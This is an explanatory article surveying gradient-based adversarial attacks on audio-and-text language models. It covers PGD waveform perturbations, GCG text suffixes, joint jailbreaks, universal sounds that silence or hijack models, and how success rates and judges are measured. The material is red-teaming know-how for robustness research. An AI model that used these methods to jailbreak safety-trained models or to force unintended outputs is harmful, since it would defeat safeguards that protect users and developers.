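# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on models that take both text and audio: how they work, what they cost and how strong they are

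## What is an adversarial attack on a model that hears and reads?

An audio language model, which some papers call a spoken language model, takes sound and written text as input and answers in text or speech. For example, a user might send it a voicemail and a typed request for a summary. An adversarial attack on such a model is a change to the recording, the text or both, computed to make the model produce an output its developers did not intend, such as a false transcript or help with a request it should refuse. Gradient-based attacks use the model's derivatives to find this change. Most people who publish these attacks are researchers measuring how robust a model is.

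### From sound wave to answer

Suppose someone gives ten seconds of speech and a typed question to Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how the speech is processed. The software first resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements per second, which produces a list of 160,000 numbers called the waveform. It then converts the waveform into a mel-spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands at each moment. Each column covers a 25-millisecond window, and the windows start 10 milliseconds apart, so the table has about 1,000 columns. A neural network called the audio encoder compresses these columns into a sequence of about 250 vectors, one for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound. Researchers usually call these vectors audio tokens.

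The typed question has a shorter way to go. A tokeniser cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary (151,643 regular tokens in this model), and a lookup table supplies a vector for each piece. From there on the language model treats both kinds of vector alike. They stand in one sequence, its attention layers mix information between positions, and it writes the answer one token at a time. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, put the whole chain in one line:

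y = f( E_A(Φ(x)), E_T(t) )

Here x is the waveform, Φ is the front end that computes the spectrogram and shortens it, and E_A is the attention layers of the audio encoder. The text tokens are t, and E_T is their lookup table. The language model is f, and y is its response.

Newer models in the same family compress the sound into fewer tokens. The encoder in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) produces 12.5 tokens per second, and the one in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) produces one about every 160 milliseconds, or about 62 for the ten seconds of audio. The waveform going into Qwen3.5-Omni still has 160,000 numbers, so someone who edits the waveform can change as many values as before.

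Another design converts audio into discrete codes before it reaches the model. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a codec replaces every 600 samples of 24 kHz audio with the number of one entry in a codebook of 4,096. These codes, 40 per second, enter the language model as text tokens do. Ordinary derivatives can't pass through the discrete choice of a codebook entry, so gradient methods that work on a continuous encoder need changes to work here.

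The probability of each word in the answer depends on both the audio vectors and the text vectors, so an attacker who controls both inputs can change that probability through either or both. The attacker can change a waveform by tiny amounts, but can change text only by whole tokens. Developers may also have guarded one input better than the other. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), observes that safety training is commonly strongest for text, and that an encoder trained on a single kind of data keeps its weaknesses when it becomes part of a combined model.

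### Perturbations, gradients and access

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that is similar to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. The modification is called a perturbation. For a recording, it is a list of numbers, written δ, that the attacker adds to the waveform sample by sample. The usual limit caps the size of every entry of δ at ε, which allows small changes everywhere; other limits allow large changes in a few places. For text, the attacker replaces or adds tokens, often by adding a suffix, a short run of tokens after the request. Text has no equivalent of a loudness limit, and anyone who reads the prompt can see the suffix.

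The perturbation δ can be much quieter than the original recording. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the speech recogniser DeepSpeech with perturbations that averaged 31 decibels below the recording, which they compare to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking.

An attacker finds δ using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the wanted one. Developers train a network by computing how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusting the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input. For the ten-second clip this gives 160,000 derivatives, one for each sample, which show whether raising that sample slightly would lower the loss. Carlini and Wagner carried this calculation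 back through the preprocessing to the raw samples, which earlier work had found difficult. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses such derivatives to change audio in repeated small steps, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses them to shortlist replacement tokens in text.

Computing the gradient requires every stage from waveform to loss to be differentiable, and in some released models the feature extraction is not. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow, 2026), the main study of attacks on text and audio together, therefore uses four models that are differentiable throughout: Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2 Audio, Gemma 3N and Qwen2.5 Omni. Its results describe only models with this property.

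A gradient-based attack also requires the model's weights. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, and black-box when the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers who know everything about the system, including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for those who have the weights but not the training data. By that standard, many of the "white-box" attacks in the literature on audio models are gray-box, since attackers like the one Fang and colleagues describe need only the weights.

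An attacker sometimes needs access to only part of the model. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) optimises a perturbation on the audio encoder of Qwen2-Audio, targeting the encoder's internal representation, without computing a gradient through the language model behind it. Encoders are often public components that several models share (Qwen2-Audio took its encoder from the speech recogniser Whisper), so access to the encoder can be easier to get than access to the whole model.

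### The shared objective

Most of these attacks minimise some version of one quantity. Let q be the text request, x the audio, δ the perturbation and y a target response that the attacker picks in advance. The attacker looks for the δ that makes

L(y | q, x + δ) = −log p(y | q, x + δ)

as small as possible, with the model's weights frozen and no entry of δ larger than ε. The probability p is a product over the tokens of y, each conditioned on the request, the altered audio and the target tokens before it. If the model gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 23 (with natural logarithms). At 0.9 each, it is about 1. An attack on both inputs adds a suffix S to the text and minimises L(y | q, S, x + δ) over S and δ.

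A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. For jailbreaks, y is usually just the opening of an answer, in which the model agrees and restates the request. This choice became standard with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), in which Zou, Wang and colleagues attacked text-only models. They decided against using a complete harmful answer as y because a request has many possible answers, any one of which may be improbable for a given model, and a full answer fits only one request. They also decided against targeting the first word alone, because in text an optimiser can make an agreeing first word more likely by steering the model to a different, harmless task.

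The objective is a proxy because it rewards only a compliant opening and relies on the model's tendency to continue as it began. That tendency is strong but not dependable. Audio models sometimes stopped right after the opening, so Fang and colleagues added a penalty for stopping there. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee a successful jailbreak, and somebody has to read the response and judge it.

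### What attackers aim for

Attackers can use the same method for different goals, often by changing only the target, y. In the older work on speech recognition, y is a false transcript. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from a public speech collection, chose ten wrong phrases for each, and got DeepSpeech to output the chosen phrase every time. They counted only exact matches, so they didn't need a judge to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

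If a model follows instructions, an attacker can also try to change its answer or the task it performs. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, optimised a short piece of sound to play before any recording. One version aimed to make the model produce the token that ends the output immediately, so that it would output nothing. A 0.64-second segment never silenced Qwen2-Audio, a 1.6-second segment silenced it for 95.5% of test recordings, and a 3.2-second segment silenced it for all of them (when the model always picked its most probable next token). Another version aimed to make the model give the output it would give under a different prompt, so that it carried out a task the user had not asked for. They also trained segments to silence the model only for speakers of one gender or one language, which an evaluator who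 looked at average performance might easily miss.

An attack can also prolong a model's output instead of silencing it. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, altered recordings to lower the probability of the end token, so that a speech model would keep generating and use up its operator's computing resources. On the 1.5-billion-parameter LFM2.5-Audio, the average response grew from 198 tokens to 942, and 87% of the altered recordings made the model reach the experiment's cap of 1,024 tokens. With random noise the average was only 206, so the increase came from the optimisation.

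These examples all aim for a particular output or behaviour. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, distinguish such targeted attacks from untargeted ones, in which the attacker maximises the loss on the correct answer and accepts any wrong answer.

Most work that combines text and audio, including that of Krishnan and colleagues, studies jailbreaks. Multimodal research as a whole is less focused on them. Of the 65 attack and vulnerability studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 21 concern jailbreaks and other safety failures, and 20 concern wrong outputs. Only 9 involve audio, while 58 involve images or video. So there is little direct evidence on whether findings about text-and-audio jailbreaks also hold for attacks that cause wrong answers or endless output.

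### One request or many

An attacker can compute a fresh perturbation for every request, as Fang and colleagues do, or look for a single universal perturbation that works on many. The second kind comes from averaging the loss over a set of Q requests, each with its own target:

minimise (1/Q) Σᵢ L(yᵢ | qᵢ, x + δ)

Krishnan and colleagues optimised a perturbation by averaging over eight requests, then tested it on 480 others. The test on other requests is essential because a universal perturbation is only useful if it works on requests it was not optimised for.

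Papers use "universal" in different ways. Krishnan and colleagues use a fixed carrier sound, such as a piece of music, and vary the typed request. Ma and colleagues vary the speech and put the same audio segment in front of it. The encoder-only attack on Qwen2-Audio also keeps one perturbation across recordings. Its tests include new speakers, other accents and one-second spoken commands, which leave very little sound to carry the perturbation. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) gives a practical reason for making an attack work across varied speech. An attacker who wants to tamper with somebody else's conversation doesn't know beforehand what that person will say, so the attacker has to average over many plausible utterances.

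A universal perturbation is the greater threat in practice, because an attacker can find it once and reuse it for any number of attempts. A per-request perturbation is more informative for estimating how badly a model can fail on a given request, because the optimiser has only one target to satisfy. Success rates for the two kinds measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

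### Why researchers attack models they can download

Computing gradients requires a model's weights, so access to weights mostly determines which models outsiders can study this way. The Qwen Team offers Qwen3.5-Omni through an API, so outside researchers can query it but cannot compute gradients through it. They can do both with Qwen2.5-Omni. Attackers can too, which is why Kapoor and colleagues consider open-source models particularly exposed.

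NIST notes that white-box access is a strong assumption. It is still useful because it lets researchers test systems and proposed defences against a worst-case adversary. Krishnan and colleagues add that gradient search is more systematic and easier to reproduce than writing prompts by hand. Jain and colleagues describe white-box results as upper bounds on vulnerability, which is accurate about the attacker's access but somewhat overstates how thorough the search is. A successful search proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may mean either that the model is robust or that the search was too short or badly tuned.

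The same asymmetry is why testing one modality at a time is a concern. Evaluators who perturb only the audio, or only the text, test the model only against attackers who leave the other input alone, but real attackers can change both. Krishnan and colleagues warn that claims of robustness based on such tests can "substantially overestimate the security of multimodal systems". Part of the argument is that an attacker who may change both inputs may also change only one, so the lowest loss a joint attack can reach is never higher than the lowest loss a single-modality attack can reach under the same limits. But this inequality concerns the best perturbation that exists, and a search with a limited number of steps may not find it. Experiments have to show whether changing the second input helps in practice, and for text and audio the main experiment so far is JAMA, the joint attack that Krishnan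 and colleagues built.

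## How are audio and text each attacked on their own?

JAMA combines two older methods, PGD for the audio and GCG for the text. Both begin each step by computing the gradient of the same loss. PGD then moves the audio samples directly along the gradient, while GCG uses it to roughly estimate which replacement tokens are worth testing. Because of this testing, a GCG step takes much more computation than a PGD step.

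### PGD on a waveform

Krishnan and colleagues write one step of PGD as

δ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π_ε( δ⁽ᵗ⁾ − η · g / ‖g‖₂ )

The perturbation after t steps is δ⁽ᵗ⁾, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, with one entry for each audio sample. A positive entry means that raising that sample would raise the loss, so the formula subtracts the gradient to lower it. The length of the gradient, ‖g‖₂, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by it keeps the gradient's direction but gives every step length η, however steeply the loss is changing. The projection Π_ε then clips each entry of the updated perturbation to the range from −ε to ε.

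In this example with invented numbers, a recording has three samples, (0.200, −0.100, 0.050), and an attacker wants a toy classifier to label it "piano". ε is 0.005, η is 0.003, and the perturbation so far is (0.004, −0.002, 0.000). A forward and a backward pass give the gradient (−2, 1, 2).

- The gradient's length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so η · g / ‖g‖₂ is (−0.002, 0.001, 0.002).
- Subtracting this from the perturbation gives (0.006, −0.003, −0.002).
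- The first entry is over the limit, and clipping reduces it to 0.005. The new perturbation is (0.005, −0.003, −0.002).
- The classifier's next input is (0.205, −0.103, 0.048).

The attacker can estimate the change in loss by multiplying each gradient entry by the change in its sample and adding the results. The unclipped step would lower the loss by about 0.009, and the clipped one should lower it by about 0.007. These estimates are accurate only near the current point, so the attacker computes a new gradient after the step and repeats the process.

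Krishnan and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps with η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001. η can be larger than ε, the limit on the change to each sample, because η is the length of the whole step, which is spread over every sample. In a ten-second clip with 160,000 samples, a typical sample moves by 0.01/√160,000 = 0.000025 per step, a fortieth of the limit.

Other papers use slightly different steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used only the sign of each gradient entry on image classifiers, so that every pixel moves by the same amount. They added the step instead of subtracting it, to raise the loss on the correct label. In the three-sample example, a sign step of 0.003 toward the target would give (0.005, −0.005, −0.003) after clipping. The middle sample would move as far as the third, although its gradient is the weakest. Fang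 and colleagues give the standard audio update with the plain gradient, without normalising it or taking its sign.

One failed run from one starting sound is weak evidence that an audio model is robust, because there is some evidence that the starting point matters. Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, optimised sounds against SALMONN, a 7-billion-parameter audio language model. The attack success rate never rose above 10% in 1,000 rounds of optimisation when they started from silence, but it passed 30% when they started from random noise. The starting point made little difference when Mądry and colleagues used PGD to attack networks that classified handwritten digits and tiny photographs. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients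 would do much better, but they did not test audio models.

### Front ends that pass no gradient

In some released audio models, a stage between the waveform and the loss passes no usable gradient, for one of two reasons.

One obstacle to computing the gradient is only a matter of programming. Krishnan and colleagues found that some feature extractors used NumPy, a library that doesn't record its operations, so the training software can't trace the calculation backwards. A spectrogram is mathematically differentiable, so the team could restore the gradient by rewriting those operations in PyTorch.

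The other reason is mathematical, so rewriting the code doesn't remove it. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) describes the problem in SpeechGPT, a model that turns each frame of sound into a discrete token. The encoder computes a feature vector for the frame, finds the nearest of K stored cluster centres, and passes on only that centre's number. If the feature had one dimension and the centres were at 0 and 1, features of 0.30 and 0.31 would both get the first centre's number. The derivative is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where the output jumps and the derivative doesn't exist. PGD therefore gets no information about which way to change the sound. Apertus 1.5 has the same kind of step.

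Kang and colleagues call this gradient shattering, a term from work on defences for image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define shattered gradients as "nonexistent or incorrect". They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on broken or misleading gradients, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partially. In some cases they did this by running the model normally in the forward pass and substituting a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

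A missing gradient therefore hinders gradient-based search, but it is weak evidence that no harmful perturbation exists. Athalye and colleagues consider gradients suspect if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, if random sampling finds failures that gradient search misses, or if the attack still fails on some inputs when its perturbation has no size limit.

Kang and colleagues got around SpeechGPT's discrete step by splitting the search into two phases. They first looked for a sequence of audio tokens that lowers the loss, ignoring the waveform. Then they optimised a waveform to make the encoder produce those tokens, using a second loss that pulls each frame's feature toward the target cluster centre and away from the others. The second phase needs gradients only through the encoder, which is differentiable. Models that pass continuous features to the language model, such as SALMONN, don't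 need a separate token search.

The two-phase attack succeeded on 60% of spoken requests to SpeechGPT, while AdvWave's success rate on Qwen2-Audio was 88%. Kang and colleagues suggest that SpeechGPT was harder to attack because of its extensive instruction tuning. The indirect search could also explain the lower rate, since any mismatch between the target tokens and those the waveform produces would weaken the attack. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Discretisation isn't general among audio language models, though Kang and colleagues write as if it were, since Krishnan and colleagues computed gradients all the way through Qwen2-Audio, one of the models in the AdvWave tests.

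Research on gradient-based attacks therefore mostly covers models with continuous front ends, and its results don't show whether models with discrete audio tokens are more or less vulnerable.

### GCG on text

Text also has a discrete step, at the input. Each token is an index into a vocabulary, so there is no token 4,000.3, and tokens 4,000 and 4,001 may be unrelated. An attacker could slightly change the vector that represents a token inside the model, but the result would almost never match any real token's vector, so nobody could type it.

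GCG gets a useful gradient by representing each token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in place i for token i. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) explains that multiplying the embedding table by this vector gives the same result as fetching row i. The multiplication has a derivative, unlike the fetch, so the backward pass gives a number for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix. Subtracting the current token's number from another token's number estimates how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one.

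A step of GCG, as Zou and colleagues define it, runs as follows:

1. Compute this gradient for every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative values.
3. Build B candidate suffixes. Each one copies the current suffix and replaces one randomly chosen position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run each candidate through the model and measure its actual loss.
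5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss.

Here is a toy version, again with invented numbers. The vocabulary is leaf, river, chair, lamp and seven. The current suffix is "lamp seven", and the target is for a toy model to answer "green" when asked for a colour. The loss is 2.0. The gradient estimates the following changes in loss:

| Position | leaf | river | chair | lamp | seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
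| First (now "lamp") | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Second (now "seven") | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0 |

With k = 2, the shortlist at both positions is leaf and river, which allows four candidates. With B = 3, the search draws three of them and scores each with a forward pass:

| Candidate | Loss predicted by the gradient | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| leaf seven | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| river seven | 1.6 | 1.7 |
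| lamp river | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The search keeps "lamp river". The swap predicted to lower the loss most, "leaf seven", actually raised it. Such errors are expected because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while a swap replaces the whole token. The gradient is still accurate enough to shorten the list of candidates, and the forward passes then measure the actual loss for each one that remains.

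PEZ and GBDA skip the forward passes that GCG uses to test candidate tokens, and instead optimise a continuous stand-in for the text. Zou and colleagues compared the three methods on making Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter text model, output an exact target string. GCG succeeded for 88 of 100 strings, and PEZ and GBDA succeeded for none.

In the published algorithm, the best candidate replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. Krishnan and colleagues therefore take the suffix with the lowest loss from the whole run.

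GCG also seems to depend more on luck than PGD does. Cardoso and colleagues used it outside security research, to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. The initial text strongly affected whether the search succeeded, and prompts optimised in parallel often ended with drastically different losses. Searches with that objective may get stuck unusually often, so the finding may not carry over fully to jailbreaks. Still, it contrasts with the tightly clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues saw with PGD on images, and is a good reason to repeat a text search from several starting points before calling a model robust.

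### What one step costs

A forward pass runs the model on an input and gives the loss. A backward pass then gives the gradient. For a single request, the two methods need the following number of passes per step:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 1 |
| GCG with 32 candidates (Krishnan and colleagues) | 33 | 1 |
| GCG with 512 candidates (Zou and colleagues) | 513 | 1 |

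Over 1,000 steps, PGD uses 1,000 forward passes, and GCG with 32 candidates uses 33,000. When the attacker averages the loss over eight requests, as Krishnan and colleagues do, a PGD step takes 8 forward and 8 backward passes, and a GCG step takes 264 forward and 8 backward. A graphics processor can evaluate many candidates at once, which saves time but doesn't reduce the computation. Zou and colleagues call the candidate evaluations "by far the dominant computation" in their method.

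GCG still takes far less compute than testing every swap. Qwen2.5-Omni has 151,643 regular tokens, so a 16-token suffix allows about 2.4 million single-token replacements. GCG uses the gradient to pick only 32 of them to test.

Each pass also takes more computation when the input is longer, and researchers usually account for this by counting FLOPs. Ten seconds of sound adds about 250 vectors to the input of Qwen2.5-Omni, far more than a typed question does. PGD has to process that sound once per step for each request. If the sound is also present while GCG scores its candidates, the model has to process it with every candidate, which accounts for most of the extra computation in a simultaneous attack on text and audio.

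### From HotFlip to audio language models

The gradient estimate in GCG was already used in *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which made a news classifier fail by changing single characters. Without the estimate, an attacker had to run the classifier on every possible change. HotFlip ranks them all after one forward and one backward pass, then combines the best ones with a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at a time. The attack changed about 4% of an article's characters on average. Changing whole words was harder, and when each replacement had to preserve the meaning of a film review, one or two changes fooled a sentiment classifier in only 2% of cases.

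Zou and colleagues avoided that difficulty in 2023 by leaving the request unchanged and allowing the suffix to be meaningless. Their method, GCG, also draws candidate replacements from all positions, whereas an earlier method called AutoPrompt chose one position in advance and tested replacements only there. With the same number of forward passes, GCG produced 88 of the 100 exact strings on Vicuna and AutoPrompt produced 25. On Llama 2, GCG produced 57 and AutoPrompt 3.

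Work on audio attacks began a month after HotFlip, with Carlini and Wagner. The PGD described above minimises the loss within a fixed loudness limit, whereas Carlini and Wagner searched for the quietest perturbation that worked. Whenever they found one that produced the chosen transcript, they lowered the limit and continued until they found no further solution. One example took about an hour on a single consumer graphics card. Their method also worked on music with no speech in it, though it needed louder changes and 20,000 steps instead of at most 5,000. They fed the files straight to the recogniser and did not test playback through a loudspeaker.

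Speech recognisers only transcribe, so they have no refusals to break. Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues applied the method to models that answer spoken questions in *SpeechGuard* (May 2024). They built their own models by combining an audio encoder with either Flan-T5 or Mistral, safety-trained them, and recorded 15 people reading 180 harmful questions. For each recording that a model had handled safely, they altered the audio with up to 100 sign-gradient steps to make the model begin its answer by complying. Between 93% and 97% of the attacks worked, depending on the model, while random noise worked in at most 7.3% of cases.

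The perturbations in SpeechGuard were more than 60 decibels quieter than the speech. This isn't directly comparable with Carlini and Wagner's 31 decibels, because SpeechGuard compares total energy and the older paper compares peaks. SpeechGuard's equation includes a projection to limit the perturbation, but the experiments left it out because the attacks succeeded with very quiet perturbations anyway. The settings still imposed a limit, because 100 steps of 0.00001 can't change any sample by more than 0.001.

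Each SpeechGuard perturbation belonged to one recording. When the team reused a perturbation on a different question, it did no better than random noise.

AdvWave followed in December 2024. Kang and colleagues call it the first jailbreak framework for large audio-language models, although SpeechGuard had appeared seven months earlier. Its main additions were the two-phase search and a way to choose the target response. Models open their answers differently (SpeechGPT, for example, often repeats the question first), and a target unlike a model's usual responses is hard to reach. Kang and colleagues therefore collected each model's responses to harmless versions of the requests and based the target on them. They put the optimised sound after the spoken request instead of on top of it, and used a penalty to make it resemble everyday noise. A language-model judge rated the attack successful on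 75% of requests, averaged over three models.

They also tested whether a text attack survives being read aloud. GCG suffixes optimised on a text model and converted to speech raised the average success rate only from 20% to 26%. *AudioJailbreak* later confirmed that advanced text jailbreaks don't transfer easily to audio through text-to-speech. One exception is AutoDAN, which produces readable prompts. In the AdvWave tests, it reached 72% on Qwen2-Audio but almost nothing on SpeechGPT. A likely reason AutoDAN can do better than GCG is that a readable prompt keeps its meaning when spoken, while a meaningless suffix depends on its exact tokens, which speech doesn't preserve.

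In February 2025, Gupta and colleagues made a single sound work with many requests. They attacked SALMONN, which takes audio and typed text together, so they could leave the request in the text and optimise only the audio. They trained with an empty text prompt and 66 hateful target sentences, so the sound couldn't depend on any particular request. They then tested it with typed requests that the model had refused. The best sounds succeeded on up to 65% of the requests closest to the training sentences, but most did much worse. When they capped the perturbation at ε values from 0.1 to 0.0001, the average success rate was 17.7%, and tighter caps did not consistently lower it.

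Gupta and colleagues also looked at how the model's own speech component transcribed the sounds. Without a size limit, the optimised noise was often transcribed as hostile first-person speech that a human listener would not hear. This suggests that some attacks worked by putting words into the audio channel. Under tight limits, however, the transcripts stayed normal and the attacks still succeeded 7% to 40% of the time, so filtering the transcript would miss some of these attacks.

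Later work has changed one part of this design at a time. Fang and colleagues update only the parts of the waveform with the strongest gradients, and other researchers have built faster variants of GCG. Krishnan and colleagues pair a typed request with an optimised sound, as Gupta and colleagues did, but also add a GCG suffix to the text.

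## How are the strength and the cost of an attack measured?

Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a judge counts the attack as a success. The judge can be a list of phrases, a language model or a person. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that any such judge is a substitute for an expert's verdict on whether the response breaks the rules, and may get that verdict wrong.

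### What counts as a success

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases. If the response doesn't start with one of them, the attack counts as a success. Fang and colleagues scored attacks this way and also with a language model that checked whether the response really helped with the request. They used 50 harmful requests in two synthetic voices, which makes 100 recordings. Each cell gives the phrase-based rate first and the model-judged rate second:

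| Model | No attack | SpeechGuard | AdvWave | Fang and colleagues' attack, updating the whole waveform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% / 0% | 100% / 42% | 70% / 45% | 100% / 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 19% / 1% | 94% / 49% | 36% / 4% | 100% / 65% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 95% / 49% | 100% / 34% | 100% / 68% | 100% / 71% |

SpeechGuard scored 100% on Qwen3-Omni by the phrase list but only 42% by the model judge, so in more than half of the tests the model neither refused nor gave any real help. The choice of judge also affects which attack looks better. SpeechGuard is 30 points ahead of AdvWave on this model by the phrase list but 3 points behind by the model judge, and a 3-point gap is too small to mean much with 100 recordings.

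Phrase lists are especially weak tests of gradient-based attacks, because these attacks optimise the opening of the response, which is all the list checks. Fang and colleagues normally stopped their search when the target opening reached an average probability of about 90% per token. When they stopped at 70% instead, the success rate on Qwen3-Omni fell only from 100% to 92% when measured by phrase list, but from 87% to 32% when judged by a model.

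Model judges make mistakes too. The judge that Fang and colleagues used for the two Qwen models often accepted LLaMA-Omni responses that merely said the task was possible. For LLaMA-Omni, they switched to Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and gave it stricter instructions, so the LLaMA-Omni row isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested four judge models against human labels of responses from four text models. The text models were given direct requests and four kinds of attack, including GCG. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many of the judges did little better than guessing. One of them, JailJudge, scored a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

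The judges would be more accurate on a normal mix of responses. In this test, people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But errors on flagged responses matter most, because those are the responses counted as successful attacks.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. If the reported rate is 80% and people agree with half of the judge's flags, the corrected rate is 40%. In one of their comparisons, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered versions of a request, which gives the judge many chances to wrongly flag a response as harmful.

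One of the four judges was Llama Guard 3, which Krishnan and colleagues used for the rates in their paper. They also ran a phrase list and saw the same trends, but this is only mildly reassuring, because phrase lists are weak judges and Schwinn and colleagues found that judges can agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. The absolute rates for JAMA are therefore uncertain. The differences between JAMA and single-modality attacks are more reliable only if Llama Guard errs about equally often on the responses to each, and Schwinn and colleagues found that judges' accuracy varies with the attack.

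Some judges seem to do much better. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks on 12 audio language models, used GPT-4o to rate each response from 1 to 5 and counted 4 or 5 as a success. On 180 responses, Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o's verdicts and people's was 0.97, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o may be a better judge than the four that Schwinn and colleagues tested, or the 180 responses may have been easier to classify. Schwinn and colleagues also used a lower threshold, counting a 3 (partial compliance) as harmful.

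### Baselines, new requests and repeated runs

An attack's success rate means little unless we also know how often the model complies with the same requests without an attack. Peng and colleagues gave their 12 models 246 harmful requests without an attack. On average, the models complied with 21.5% of the spoken requests and 17.0% of the typed ones. The models differed widely, with LLaMA-Omni complying with 58.9% of the spoken requests and GPT-4o-Audio with 3.3%.

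In Fang and colleagues' results, the 87% success rate on Qwen3-Omni is all due to the attack, but the 71% on LLaMA-Omni is only 22 points above the 49% rate with no attack. SpeechGuard's 34% on LLaMA-Omni is 15 points below that 49%, possibly because its target response was poorly chosen. When Fang and colleagues replaced their target, which matched LLaMA-Omni's usual style, with a standard agreeing phrase, their success rate on that model fell from 72% to 48%.

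An attack that adds sound also needs a baseline with unoptimised sound. In early trials, Krishnan and colleagues found that plain noise made hand-written text attacks on Qwen2 Audio more successful, though it had no effect on some other models. Their published no-attack condition has neither a suffix nor any sound, so comparing it with an audio attack doesn't separate the effect of the optimisation from the effect of adding any sound.

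Krishnan and colleagues optimised their attack on eight requests and tested it on 480, which shows whether it works beyond the original eight. The large test set also keeps sampling error small. If the true success rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points with 480 independent requests and 10 points with 100.

The search for an attack can go well or badly depending on the training requests and the starting point, and adding test requests doesn't reduce this variation. Krishnan and colleagues therefore repeated every experiment with five random seeds. Suppose five runs of an attack gave success rates of 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. The mean is 50% and the standard error is 3.5 points. With only five runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.8 standard errors to each side, from about 40% to 60%. Krishnan and colleagues report standard errors, and readers who mistake these for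 confidence intervals will overestimate how precise the results are.

Papers also differ in how many attempts they allow per request. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing such results is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Peng and colleagues count one text attack as successful if any of 40 rewritten requests works, and Best-of-N if any of 600 altered recordings does. With 40 independent attempts per request, an attack that works on 5% of attempts would succeed at least once on 87% of requests. Judge errors also accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on 33% of requests after 40 attempts. Krishnan and colleagues and Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring one response per request, generated by always picking the most probable next token.

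### How large is a perturbation?

Audio samples normally range from −1 to 1, so Krishnan and colleagues' limit of ε = 0.001 on the change to each sample is a thousandth of the maximum amplitude. Fang and colleagues allow 0.1, a hundred times more. But most samples may change by far less than ε, particularly when the loss penalizes the perturbation's total energy, as Fang and colleagues' loss does.

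The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) describes the perturbation that the attacker actually ends up with. It compares the energy of the recording with the energy of the perturbation, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( Σ xᵢ² / Σ δᵢ² )

In the PGD example in the previous section, the recording's three samples were (0.200, −0.100, 0.050), and the perturbation after one step was (0.005, −0.003, −0.002). The energy of the recording is 0.0400 + 0.0100 + 0.0025 = 0.0525, and the energy of the perturbation is 0.000025 + 0.000009 + 0.000004 = 0.000038. The recording therefore has about 1,382 times the energy of the perturbation, which is an SNR of 31.4 decibels. Raising the SNR by another 20 decibels would require a perturbation with a tenth of the amplitude.

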